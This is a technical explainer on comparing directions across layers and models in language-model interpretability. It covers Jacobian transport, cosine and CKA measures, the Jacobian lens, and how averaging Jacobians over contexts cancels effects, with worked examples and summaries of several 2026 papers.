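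Carrying a probe forward means multiplying it by $J^{-\top}$, the same matrix that converts probes under a change of coordinates. This matrix exists only if $J$ is invertible. Multiplying the probe by $J$ treats it as a steering vector. In the example, the probe $(1, 1)$ should become $(0.1, 1)$ at the later layer, but multiplying by $J$ gives $(10, 1)$, which has a cosine of only 0.20 with the correct result.

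### Angles between carried directions

The cosine between two steering vectors after transport is

$$\cos(Jv_1, Jv_2) = \frac{v_1^\top J^\top J\, v_2}{\sqrt{v_1^\top J^\top J\, v_1}\,\sqrt{v_2^\top J^\top J\, v_2}}.$$

When a linear map $J$ carries two directions to another layer, their new cosine is the cosine of the original vectors under the inner product $J^\top J$. With $J = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, the perpendicular vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ become $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and their cosine rises from 0 to $99/101$, or about 0.98. It rises because $J$ multiplies the coordinate they share by 10 and leaves the one on which they differ unchanged. The same map lowers the cosine of $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, 10)$ from about 0.98 to 0, because they become $(10, 10)$ and $(-10, 10)$, which are perpendicular.

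The possible change in angle depends on how unevenly $J$ stretches the space. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, two perpendicular directions can reach a cosine of at most

$$\frac{\kappa^2 - 1}{\kappa^2 + 1}.$$

The limit is 0.98 for $\kappa = 10$, so the example is the worst case. The limit falls to 0.6 for $\kappa = 2$ and to about 0.1 for $\kappa = 1.1$. If $J$ stretches every direction equally, it changes no angles.

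Uneven stretching also widens the null distribution. The stretches along $J$'s principal axes are its singular values $\sigma_i$, and carrying random directions through $J$ gives them an effective dimension of

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

Suppose $J$ multiplies ten of 4,096 dimensions by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged. Then $D$ is about 249, and the standard deviation of the cosine between unrelated directions rises from 0.016 to 0.063. The effect may be much larger over a whole model. Golden found that a few singular directions dominate the detached Jacobians. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions corresponded to candidate next words such as "most". If the ordinary Jacobian is similarly concentrated, two unrelated changes to a token could produce nearly parallel changes at the output, just because both make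 the same few words more or less likely.

Carrying a direction $v$ forward with $J$ and back with $J^\top$ doesn't generally return $v$, unless $J$ is a rotation, possibly combined with uniform scaling. In the example, $(1, 1)$ goes forward to $(10, 1)$ and back to $(100, 1)$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$. The round trip yields a reading direction, the gradient of the score that a probe along $Jv$ would give. Recovering $v$ requires $J^{-1}$, which amplifies any error along the axes that $J$ stretches least.

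### What the skip connection contributes

Each transformer layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so a single layer's Jacobian at one token position is

$$J = I + M,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ is the Jacobian of what the layer adds. The carried direction is $v + Mv$, which always includes the original $v$. The identity term is absent when the later activation is at a later token position, because only attention connects different positions.

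Let $J = I + M$, and suppose $Mv$ is perpendicular to $v$ and a fifth as long. The cosine between $v$ and $Jv$ is then $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or 0.98. If every layer applies its own random $M$ of this relative size, the squared length grows by 4% per layer but the component along $v$ stays the same. The cosine between the original and the carried direction is 0.82 after 10 layers and 0.46 after 40. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.82 is more than 50 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, even though the layers in this example compute nothing useful. The same network with randomly initialised layers is a better baseline than random directions.

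Near the output, few layers remain to change a direction, so the skip connection pushes the cosine between the original and carried directions towards 1 whatever those layers compute. The Jacobian lens, which carries each token's unembedding vector back to an earlier layer through an averaged Jacobian, shows this effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared these J-lens vectors with those of the older logit lens, which applies the unembedding vectors to earlier layers without transport. The average cosine between a token's two vectors was near 0 up to about layer 33, rose to about 0.7 over the 20 layers after layer 38, and approached 1 in the last few layers, where the averaged Jacobian approaches the identity.

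Even when the cosine reached about 0.7, the two lenses rarely agreed on the top token. At that cosine, the part of one unit vector that is perpendicular to the other is about as long as the part along it, so an activation can easily give the two vectors different scores. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the near-zero cosines in early layers to the J-lens vectors lying within a small subspace there, while the unembedding vectors spread over the whole space.

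### One concept at several depths

Researchers can also extract a concept's direction separately at each layer and compare the results without transport. For difference-in-means directions at the same token position, the skip connection has a simple consequence. If $f(h)$ is what a layer adds, then

$$\Delta\mu^{(l+1)} = \Delta\mu^{(l)} + \Delta\mu_f^{(l)},$$

where $\Delta\mu_f^{(l)}$ is the difference in means of $f(h)$. The direction at one layer is therefore part of the direction at the next. If the layer adds a perpendicular difference half as long as the existing one, the cosine between the two layers' directions is 0.89. High cosines between neighbouring layers are therefore expected even if each layer adds something new about the concept.

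A direction from an earlier layer can persist in a distant later layer even when the cosine between the directions found at the two layers is low. If the difference in class means is $(1, 0)$ at layer 10 and $(1, 3)$ at layer 20, the cosine is 0.32, but a probe along $(1, 0)$ separates the class means by the same amount at both layers.

Comparing two concepts within one layer avoids these problems, since both directions lie in the same activation space. In their study of risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues scale each direction to length 1 at each layer, compute absolute cosines within the layer, and then average them over layers. They also use a separate basis for each layer when they project one set of directions out of another. Neither step requires the coordinates to keep their meaning from layer to layer.

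The average cosine over layers is less precise than the number of layers suggests, because the residual stream carries much of each direction into the next layer, which makes the cosines at neighbouring layers similar. The average can also hide a change with depth. If two concepts have a cosine of 0.6 in the first half of a model and 0 in the second, the average is 0.3, though there may be no layer where the cosine is close to that. Reporting the cosine at every layer makes the change visible.

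Transport can help explain a low cosine between directions from different layers. If carrying the layer-10 direction forward gives a vector close to the layer-20 direction, the intervening layers may have transformed the first into the second. The test needs directions for other concepts as controls, because a $J$ dominated by a few strong channels would map many directions close to the same target.

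### Comparing whole sets of directions

With many directions at each layer, a researcher can compare how they are arranged instead of comparing each direction with its counterpart. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this in three steps. It builds a matrix $K$ of similarities between all pairs of directions at one layer and a matrix $L$ for the same pairs at another layer. It then centres both matrices so that every row and column has mean zero. Finally, it treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine between them:

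$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities among vectors in one layer with the similarities among vectors in the other, so the layers need not share coordinates. If all the directions lie in a plane and rotate by 90 degrees, each has a cosine of 0 with its old version, but the CKA is 1 because the similarities within each set are unchanged. Uneven stretching changes CKA. For the four vectors $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, multiplying by $\mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and using cosines as the similarities gives a CKA of 0.71 between the old and new sets.

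Gurnee and colleagues computed the CKA between J-lens vectors for every pair of layers in Anthropic's Claude models. The layers fell into three blocks, with high similarity within each block. The early block covers about a third of the layers, the middle block is the longest, and the late block contains only the last few layers. They propose that the middle block holds concepts that the model can use in reasoning and could put into words, while the late block prepares the next token.

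Skip connections alone would make nearby layers similar, but that similarity should fade gradually with distance. The block boundaries are therefore better evidence of a change than the high values inside the blocks. However, Gurnee and colleagues caution that plotting only a subset of layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that some models have more gradual transitions or smaller blocks within the large ones. They also leave open why the early block differs. Early layers may not yet contain concepts that the model could verbalise, or the averaged Jacobian may fail to detect those concepts so far from the output.

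To check the first boundary without the lens, they mixed the input embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This is evidence that processing changes near the boundary, although it doesn't show what the earlier layers contain.

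### Fitted maps and shared dictionaries

A researcher can also learn a map between layers from data. The tuned lens, for example, has a trained matrix and constant vector for each layer, which transform the activation so that it predicts the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the model, tuned-lens and logit-lens vectors had a cosine of about 0.9, yet the two lenses gave very different token predictions. When they removed the tuned lens's constant vector, the predictions became almost identical. The constant shifts the token scores without changing the lens vectors, so the cosine between those vectors doesn't reflect this shift.

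A fitted map also reflects correlations that the later layer doesn't use. Suppose two coordinates are always equal in the data and the later layer uses only the first. The derivative is $(1, 0)$, but in a regression any weights that sum to 1 fit equally well, and a slight penalty on large weights leads to $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the derivative. Stein's lemma shows that the least-squares map equals the average Jacobian if the earlier activations are normally distributed and the later activation depends only on them, but real activations meet neither condition.

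Which map is better therefore depends on what it is used for. Gurnee and colleagues report that, at every depth, the tuned lens predicted the model's output best and the J-lens predicted it worst. But on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's vector for that concept.

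Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, use the vocabulary instead of a single matrix to carry information between layers. Each layer $\ell$ has a dictionary $D_\ell$ with one column per token, which is the token's J-lens vector scaled to length 1. To transport an activation $h$ from layer $\ell$ to layer $m$, they find nonnegative coefficients $a$, most of them zero, such that $D_\ell a$ is close to $h$, and then compute $D_m a$. An activation made of 2 parts "ocean" and 1 part "fish" at layer $\ell$ becomes 2 parts "ocean" and 1 part "fish" at layer $m$, although the vectors for both words have changed.

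This works only if the coefficients can be recovered. Let $\Phi_\ell$ be the procedure that finds them. The recovery error is

$$\varepsilon_\ell(a) = \|\Phi_\ell(D_\ell a) - a\|,$$

the difference between the coefficients used to build a vector and those found when the procedure is applied to it. Wu and colleagues prove that the final error is at most the sum of the coefficient errors along the way, multiplied by the largest stretch of the last dictionary. That multiplier can be large. A dictionary of 150,000 unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions stretches some direction by a factor of at least 6, and by more if the vectors have a large common component. Recovery is also difficult if two tokens have almost the same vector at one layer. The procedure may confuse or blend them, and the mistake matters if their vectors differ more at the other layer.

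Even perfect recovery of the coefficients doesn't preserve cosines between transported activations. The dot product of activations with coefficients $a$ and $b$ is $a^\top D_\ell^\top D_\ell\, b$ at one layer and $a^\top D_m^\top D_m\, b$ at the other, so their cosine changes if the tokens' vectors form different angles at the second layer. The method also drops whatever the dictionary can't represent. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of about 25 J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the activations' variance than the same number of random directions. Dictionary transport may therefore suit a recognisable set of words better than an arbitrary steering vector.

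### Directions from different models

Two models have no shared coordinates, so a raw cosine between their directions is meaningless. If one of two identical models had its residual stream rotated at random, matching directions would have an expected cosine of 0. If the models have different widths, the cosine is undefined. A comparison therefore needs either a measure such as CKA, which uses only similarities within each model, or a map fitted between the two spaces.

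Murphy and Brostow (2026) used both in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. The platonic representation hypothesis holds that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world. Murphy and Brostow tested whether internal directions also affect outputs similarly across models. They first computed J-lens vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families, then compared models from different families using a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, so that unrelated sets score 0 on average. The score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers.

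| Vectors compared across model families | CKA |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors, late layers | 0.78 |
| The same, with similarities predictable from word statistics removed | 0.72 |
| Unembedding vectors alone ($J = I$) | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors through randomly initialised layers | 0.57 |
| J-lens vectors with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

Comparing 0.78 with the shuffled baseline overstates what the trained layers contribute. Skip connections bring the J-lens vectors close to the unembedding vectors even in a network with random layers, and the unembedding vectors already agree across families. That makes 0.57 or 0.64 a better baseline than zero.

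Murphy and Brostow also repeated the comparison with an inner product that weights directions by the covariance of the activations, so that the result doesn't depend on the coordinates. Agreement was 0.91 in late layers, compared with 0.58 with $J = I$ and 0.54 with random layers. The activations were the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from the Jacobians. Ordinary cosines apparently understate what the trained layers contribute.

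Murphy and Brostow used orthogonal Procrustes to fit a rotation, allowing reflections, that maps one model's J-lens vectors onto another's. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the centred vectors for the same words in the two models, the singular value decomposition $Y^\top X = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives the best-fitting map, $R = UV^\top$. A perfect fit is possible exactly when all dot products between word vectors agree in the two models, up to a common scale. Two sets that agree up to rotation therefore have the same angles between their vectors and the same relative lengths.

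Even a rotation can partly fit unrelated data. Between language models, the similarity after rotation was 0.77 on the words used for fitting, but it was still 0.40 when the word pairs were shuffled. The main test therefore used new words. Murphy and Brostow fitted each rotation on 6,000 words, used it to carry over the vectors for 300 others, and added these to the receiving model's activations. They then recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and correlated these changes with those caused by the receiving model's own vector for the same word.

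Halfway through the models, the correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the best unrestricted linear map. In late layers, the values were 0.72 and 0.78. Rotations fitted on shuffled pairs gave no positive correlation. Rescaling each model's axes by its own covariance before and after the rotation raised the rotation's correlation to 0.84 halfway through and 0.77 in late layers, almost matching the unrestricted map. The models therefore differ by approximately a rotation, and most of the remaining difference is in how far each model's vectors spread along its own axes.

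Angles within each model are well defined because of normalisation. The next layer's weights can compensate for a rotation of the residual stream but not for unequal rescaling before RMS normalisation. Murphy and Brostow prove more generally that the only linear changes these weights can undo are rotations with uniform scaling, which preserve every angle.

This argument concerns one model at a time and doesn't explain why separately trained models should agree. When Murphy and Brostow trained small image classifiers with and without normalisation layers, removing normalisation did not reduce the rotation's performance relative to the best linear map. They conjecture that the models agree because they learn the same relations among concepts, but leave testing this to future work.

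The evidence for agreement between language and vision is weaker. Murphy and Brostow paired each of the 23 language models with each of 19 image classifiers, which were trained without any text to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered categories. They fitted rotations on some category names and used them to carry over vectors for other categories. In all 437 pairs and in both directions, adding a carried vector raised the score of the intended category or word. But the increase was only 23% of what the image classifier's own vector achieved, and 20% in the other direction. About two-thirds of the increase also applied to closely related categories, so much of what transferred was general, such as the difference between animals and vehicles.

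In these pairs, the rotations achieved 84–85% of the best linear map's effect, but that map achieved only 27% and 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. When the fit from image classifiers to language models needed heavy regularisation, the linear map also approached a form whose rotational part is exactly the Procrustes solution. A high ratio between the two effects is then weaker evidence that the spaces differ by a rotation.

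The effects were much larger in Qwen3-VL, which is trained on images and text and answers questions about pictures. Murphy and Brostow took an "elephant minus dog" direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the part of Qwen3-VL that processes the image. When they added such directions to one half of an image that had the original object in both halves, the model's answers placed the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, compared with 0% for shuffled rotations. On whole images, plain unembedding vectors did nearly as well as J-lens vectors when a linear map carried them over (78% against 84% in the smallest version of the model), so most of the success doesn't depend on the language model's intermediate layers.

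For some image models, random networks produced about as much agreement as trained ones, or more. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels, so Murphy and Brostow had to train a classifier on top to obtain J-lens vectors. These vectors agreed with language models at 0.140, measured by shared nearest neighbours, while vectors from the same networks with random layers scored 0.174. The trained networks' activations agreed at 0.215. In models that match images with captions, the agreement came from the part that processes text. Image networks with random weights agreed with one another about as well as trained ones when both used the trained text part to define the words' directions.

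## What cancels when the Jacobian is averaged over contexts?

The Jacobian differs from input to input, so researchers often map directions between layers using its average over many inputs. Effects that change sign between contexts cancel in this average, so a direction can have a strong effect on every input but none under the averaged map. The averaged map can also give two directions a cosine similarity that they don't have in any individual context.

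### From single Jacobians to the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues build the averaged Jacobian in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by starting with one prompt, one layer $\ell$ and one source position $t$. A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ affects the final-layer activation at the same position and at every later position $t'$, because attention only carries information forward. Each pair of positions has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over source positions, over target positions from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

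$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The J-lens vector of a token with unembedding vector $u$ is $J_\ell^\top u$. To read an activation $h$, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$, normalises the result and scores every token with the unembedding vectors. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over contexts. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies the lens to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in a 34-layer Gemma model. The top-ranked word in layers 22 to 24 is "spiders", which is a step towards the answer rather than a plausible next word.

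The formula doesn't specify how much weight each target position gets. According to *REVEAL* (2026), which uses the lens in work on steering AI agents, the published code sums the Jacobians over target positions and averages over source positions and contexts. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, do the same in extending the lens to Mamba models, which carry information forward in a recurrent state. They use prompts of up to 128 tokens and leave out the first 16 positions and the last. A full-length prompt then has 111 usable positions and 6,216 source–target pairs, of which only 1.8% have the same source and target position. Averaging over each source's targets first would raise the weight of these same-position pairs to 4.8%, because source positions near the end have few later targets.

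Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change any cosine, but changing how the position pairs are weighted in the average can. Same-position Jacobians contain the identity matrix from the skip connection, which never cancels because it is the same in every context. The more weight these Jacobians get, the closer the J-lens vectors come to plain unembedding vectors.

### Why average at all

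Gurnee and colleagues average because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word when an activation contains a given direction with how the model uses the concept in that particular prompt. Suppose a direction for France raises the score of "Paris" only in prompts about capitals and of "French" only in prompts about languages, but slightly raises the score of "France" in every prompt. If each kind of question makes up one prompt in fifty, averaging divides the effects on "Paris" and "French" by fifty and leaves the effect on "France" unchanged.

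Averaging the Jacobian over contexts is a reasonable way to isolate what a direction does in general, but it makes a J-lens vector a poor guide to what the direction does in one prompt. *J-Space* notes that the effect in a single prompt has to be tested by intervention. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold for several variants of the lens, including one that counts only same-position effects and one that holds attention patterns fixed.

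### Two contexts with opposite effects

In the France example, averaging dilutes the context-specific effects. It removes an effect altogether when contexts reverse its sign. Suppose a model meets two equally common contexts, with Jacobians

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{J} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

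The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular at the source layer. Carrying them forward gives:

| | At the source | Context 1 | Context 2 | Averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | $(1,1)$ | $(1,2)$ | $(1,-2)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Second direction | $(1,-1)$ | $(1,-2)$ | $(1,2)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| Cosine | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1 |

The two directions have partly opposite effects in each context, but identical effects under the averaged map. The averaged map also sends $(0,1)$ to zero, even though this direction has the largest effect of any unit vector in each context, a response of length 2.

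J-lens vectors behave the same way. Take two tokens with unembedding vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. In context 1, the gradients of their scores are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$, with a cosine of −0.6, and context 2 swaps the gradients. Averaging over the two contexts gives both tokens the J-lens vector $(1,0)$. Moving along $(0,1)$ raises one score and lowers the other in every context, but a researcher who looked only at the J-lens vectors would conclude that anything that promotes one token promotes the other equally.

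The part that cancels is the variance of the response. For any direction $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\|J_c v\|^2 = \|\bar{J}v\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_c\|(J_c - \bar{J})v\|^2.$$

For $v = (1,1)$, the mean squared response is 5, of which 1 survives averaging and 4 does not.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that a lens, like any linear map, defines its own inner product at the source layer, so changing the lens changes how directions compare. The averaged map uses the inner product $\bar{J}^\top\bar{J}$, which is $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ in the example. Averaging the inner products $J_c^\top J_c$ of the individual contexts instead gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ and a cosine of −0.6, the same as in each context. Opposite responses to the same direction do not cancel in this second average, though contexts with large responses count for more.

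Averaging can also hide changes of angle when no entry of the Jacobian changes sign. Suppose the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ in one context and $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ in the other. The cosine between $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ goes from 0 to 0.98 in the first context and to −0.98 in the second. The mean Jacobian, $\mathrm{diag}(5.5, 5.5)$, stretches every direction equally and leaves the cosine at 0. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) constructs a version for any number of dimensions. Every matrix in that version has the same steeply falling singular values, but these are assigned to input directions at random. As the number of matrices grows, all the singular values of the mean approach the same number.

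### Response size, lag coherence and context coherence

Ostrow and colleagues split the length of the averaged response into three factors. A context $c$ in their notation is a text together with a source position. $K_{c,\tau}$ is the Jacobian from that position to the final layer $\tau$ tokens later, where the lag $\tau$ runs from 1 to $H$. Starting at 1 leaves out the same-position Jacobian, and with it the direct contribution of the skip connection. Averaging over lags gives one matrix $G_c$ per context, and averaging those over contexts gives the lens matrix $J_H$. For a unit vector $v$, the three factors are

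$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|J_H v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|}.$$

When they are multiplied, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves

$$\|J_H v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The average response size $a$ measures how strongly a push along $v$ affects the final layer, regardless of the effect's direction. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how far the effects on successive tokens point the same way. Ostrow and colleagues expect it to be high for a feature such as the document's topic and low for the type of word, which changes from token to token. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures how far the effects agree between contexts. Their example is a prompt with the rule "today is opposite day", which requires the model to process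 each feature differently. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1 because the length of an average never exceeds the average of the lengths.

In the example with two contexts there is only one lag, so $\rho_\tau = 1$ and the other factors are:

| Unit direction | Average response | Context coherence | Length after the averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

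Context coherence $\rho_c$ equals the mean resultant length $R$ when all the responses have the same length; otherwise, it gives longer responses more weight. With many contexts and similar lengths, a coherence of 0.45 means that a direction's effects in two randomly chosen contexts have an average cosine of only about 0.2.

The split between the two coherences depends on which average comes first. Suppose a push along $v$ changes some output by $+1$ and then $-1$ over two tokens in one context, and by $-1$ and then $+1$ in another. The total is zero in either order, but the loss counts toward lag coherence if we average over lags first and toward context coherence if we average over contexts first. The product of the two coherences is the same either way, so the order doesn't affect cosines computed from $J_H$.

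The largest singular value of the lens matrix is the maximum of $a\,\rho_\tau\,\rho_c$ over all unit directions, and each later singular value is the maximum over unit directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. A J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the input directions that attain these maxima, where each weight is the singular value times the dot product between the token's unembedding vector and the corresponding output direction. J-lens vectors for all tokens therefore tend to point towards directions with large, consistent effects.

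Averaging the Jacobian over contexts can raise the cosines between unrelated tokens. Suppose that in every context the Jacobian multiplies each of 4,096 perpendicular directions by 1 or −1, and that the sign is constant for 100 of them and random for the rest. In any one context, the cosine between the gradients of two unrelated tokens has a standard deviation of 0.016. The averaged map keeps only the 100 consistent directions, so the cosine between the tokens' J-lens vectors has a standard deviation of 0.1. A cosine of 0.2 would be 13 standard deviations from zero for the single-context gradients and 2 for the J-lens vectors.

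### Coherent directions need not carry much variance

A direction can survive averaging even if activations hardly vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional model. A push along the first axis has the same effect at every lag in every context, while the effect of a push along the second axis changes sign with each token and between contexts. The averaged Jacobian keeps only the first axis, and every nonzero J-lens vector lies along it.

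The activations can have any covariance without changing these Jacobians. If their variance is $\beta$ along the first axis and 1 along the second, the first axis accounts for a share of

$$\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, this is about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises it to 99% without changing the J-lens vectors.

Ostrow and colleagues connect this result to the small share of activation variance that sparse combinations of J-lens vectors explain. That small share isn't evidence for the theory, which is equally compatible with a large one. The proof does explain why a J-lens vector and a difference in means for the same concept can have a low cosine. Differences in means tend to lie where activations vary most, and averaging Jacobians takes no account of that variance.

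### What happens in trained models

Ostrow and colleagues tested how closely an averaged Jacobian resembles the individual matrices that go into it. They computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B), using 96 short texts from 16 datasets that included Wikipedia in six languages, computer code, poems, contracts and recipes. Each Jacobian measures how a small change in the middle of the model affects the last block one token ahead. They compared the 100 largest singular values of the individual matrices with those of the mean, and also compared the subspaces that the leading singular vectors span. They present the results as two-dimensional plots to demonstrate that the mean can differ greatly from the individual matrices.

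This is a good reason not to treat the averaged Jacobian as a typical Jacobian. But it doesn't show which directions cancel, or by how much, because singular values and subspaces summarise whole matrices. The comparison also covers only one lag, so it leaves out any cancellation between tokens. Measuring $\rho_c$ for particular concept directions in the same four models would answer the question more directly.

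Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory itself on small two-layer transformers. They trained them on sequences generated by three hidden variables, each of which moves around a ring of states. Some tokens reveal the current states and others reveal nothing, so a good predictor has to keep track of the variables between the tokens that reveal them. For this task, they could write down the optimal predictor, a Bayes filter, and calculate all three factors exactly.

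Three changes to the task each alter one factor. A variable that keeps its state for longer has a larger average response, because a sighting stays useful for more tokens. A variable that rotates has lower lag coherence. For example, if a sighting's influence shrinks to 0.8 of its previous value with each token, the effects for a stationary variable add up to $0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = 4$. If the variable jumps to the opposite side of the ring at every step, the signs alternate and the sum is $-0.8 + 0.64 - \dots = -0.44$. The individual responses are just as large, but the lag coherence is only 0.11. To vary context coherence, Ostrow and colleagues added a key, visible in the preceding token, that determines whether the displayed state is the true one or its opposite.

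The order of the variables in the J-lens mostly matched the theory:

- With three levels of persistence, the lens ranked the variables by response size in every training run, at both layers.
- With three speeds of rotation, it ranked them by lag coherence in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.
- With three kinds of key, it ranked them by context coherence, but the results were noisier. Several leading directions matched other quantities, such as the key itself.

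The theory also predicted how persistent a stationary variable must be to overtake a rotating one. The prediction was exact for the Bayes filter and off by up to about 0.07 for the transformers (persistence ranges from 0 to 1).

In the test with keys, the transformers differed clearly from the Bayes filter on one variable, whose key reversed the state half the time. The filter has a context coherence of zero for that variable, but the transformers had a much higher one. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards extracting information that doesn't depend on context. If that holds for large models, less would cancel than the structure of a task implies. The evidence comes from one toy task, and they list the restriction to toy models as a limitation.

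Ostrow and colleagues keep effects at different tokens from cancelling by multiplying the Jacobian at lag $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging. When $\omega = \pi$, this factor alternates in sign, so effects that flip sign with every token add up. In their toy models, each $\omega$ brought out the variables that rotate at the matching speed. Cancellation between contexts has no equally simple remedy, because contexts have no natural order. A researcher would have to know which feature of a context reverses the effect and average separately over contexts with and without it.

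### The best direction for the expected effect

The averaged Jacobian is nevertheless exactly right for one purpose. Murphy and Brostow consider an experimenter who adds the same small vector $\delta$ in every context and wants to raise a token's score as much as possible on average. If the token has unembedding vector $u$, the expected change is, to first order,

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[u \cdot J_c\,\delta\right] = u \cdot \mathbb{E}_c[J_c]\,\delta = (\bar{J}^\top u)\cdot\delta.$$

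The expectation moves inside because the expression is linear in $J_c$. Among vectors $\delta$ of a given length, the one that points along $\bar{J}^\top u$, the J-lens vector, gives the largest dot product, however much the Jacobians differ between contexts. In the full version, Murphy and Brostow add $\delta$ at every token position and sum the effects over all later positions, which matches the sum in the published code.

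This result also holds in the two-context example. For the token with unembedding vector $(1,1)$, a unit step along the J-lens vector $(1,0)$ raises the score by 1 in both contexts. A unit step along $(1,2)$, the gradient in context 1, raises the score by 2.24 there but lowers it by 1.34 in context 2, for an average increase of 0.45. No unit step raises the score more on average than the one along the J-lens vector, but in each context a unit step along that context's own gradient raises it by 2.24.

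The averaged Jacobian can be used to predict a fixed intervention's expected effect correctly, but the prediction can be wrong for a particular input. A direction with zero expected effect may do nothing in any context, or it may raise a score by 2 in half of all contexts and lower it by 2 in the other half. This difference may not matter much to someone choosing a steering vector to use on every prompt, since neither case offers a dependable gain, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the model computes.

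The derivation also treats the factor by which the final normalisation divides the activation as fixed. This factor varies between contexts, so the best direction for the expected unnormalised score can differ slightly from the best direction for the expected logit. Contexts where the final activation has a large norm count for less in the expected logit.

Murphy and Brostow tested the prediction in 19 language models from five families. They added J-lens vectors at about half depth, scaled to the length of a typical activation, which is a large step for a first-order theory. In 18 of the models, the intended word ranked first among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth and 98.7% deeper in the model. The theory also predicts that adding one word's vector will raise another word's score in proportion to the dot product of their J-lens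 vectors. The predicted and measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 when the words were shuffled.

These results show that enough survives the averaging to steer reliably towards single words. They don't measure how much a vector's effect varied between prompts. They also provide little evidence about directions that cancel, because the test starts from J-lens vectors, which contain only what the averaged map keeps.

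### The averaged Jacobian as a least-squares fit

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the averaged Jacobian as a prediction. They ask which linear map, together with a constant, best predicts the average of the current and future final-layer activations from an earlier activation $h$. If $f(h)$ is the quantity to predict, and $h$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the least-squares answer is

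$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

By Stein's lemma, this map equals the averaged Jacobian if the activations are normally distributed. Yan and colleagues derive the result in two steps. If $p(h)$ is the probability density of the activations, integration by parts turns the average derivative of $f$ into an average of $f$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\mathbb{E}\left[f(h)\,\nabla\log p(h)^\top\right].$$

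For a normal distribution, $\nabla \log p(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives $W^*$.

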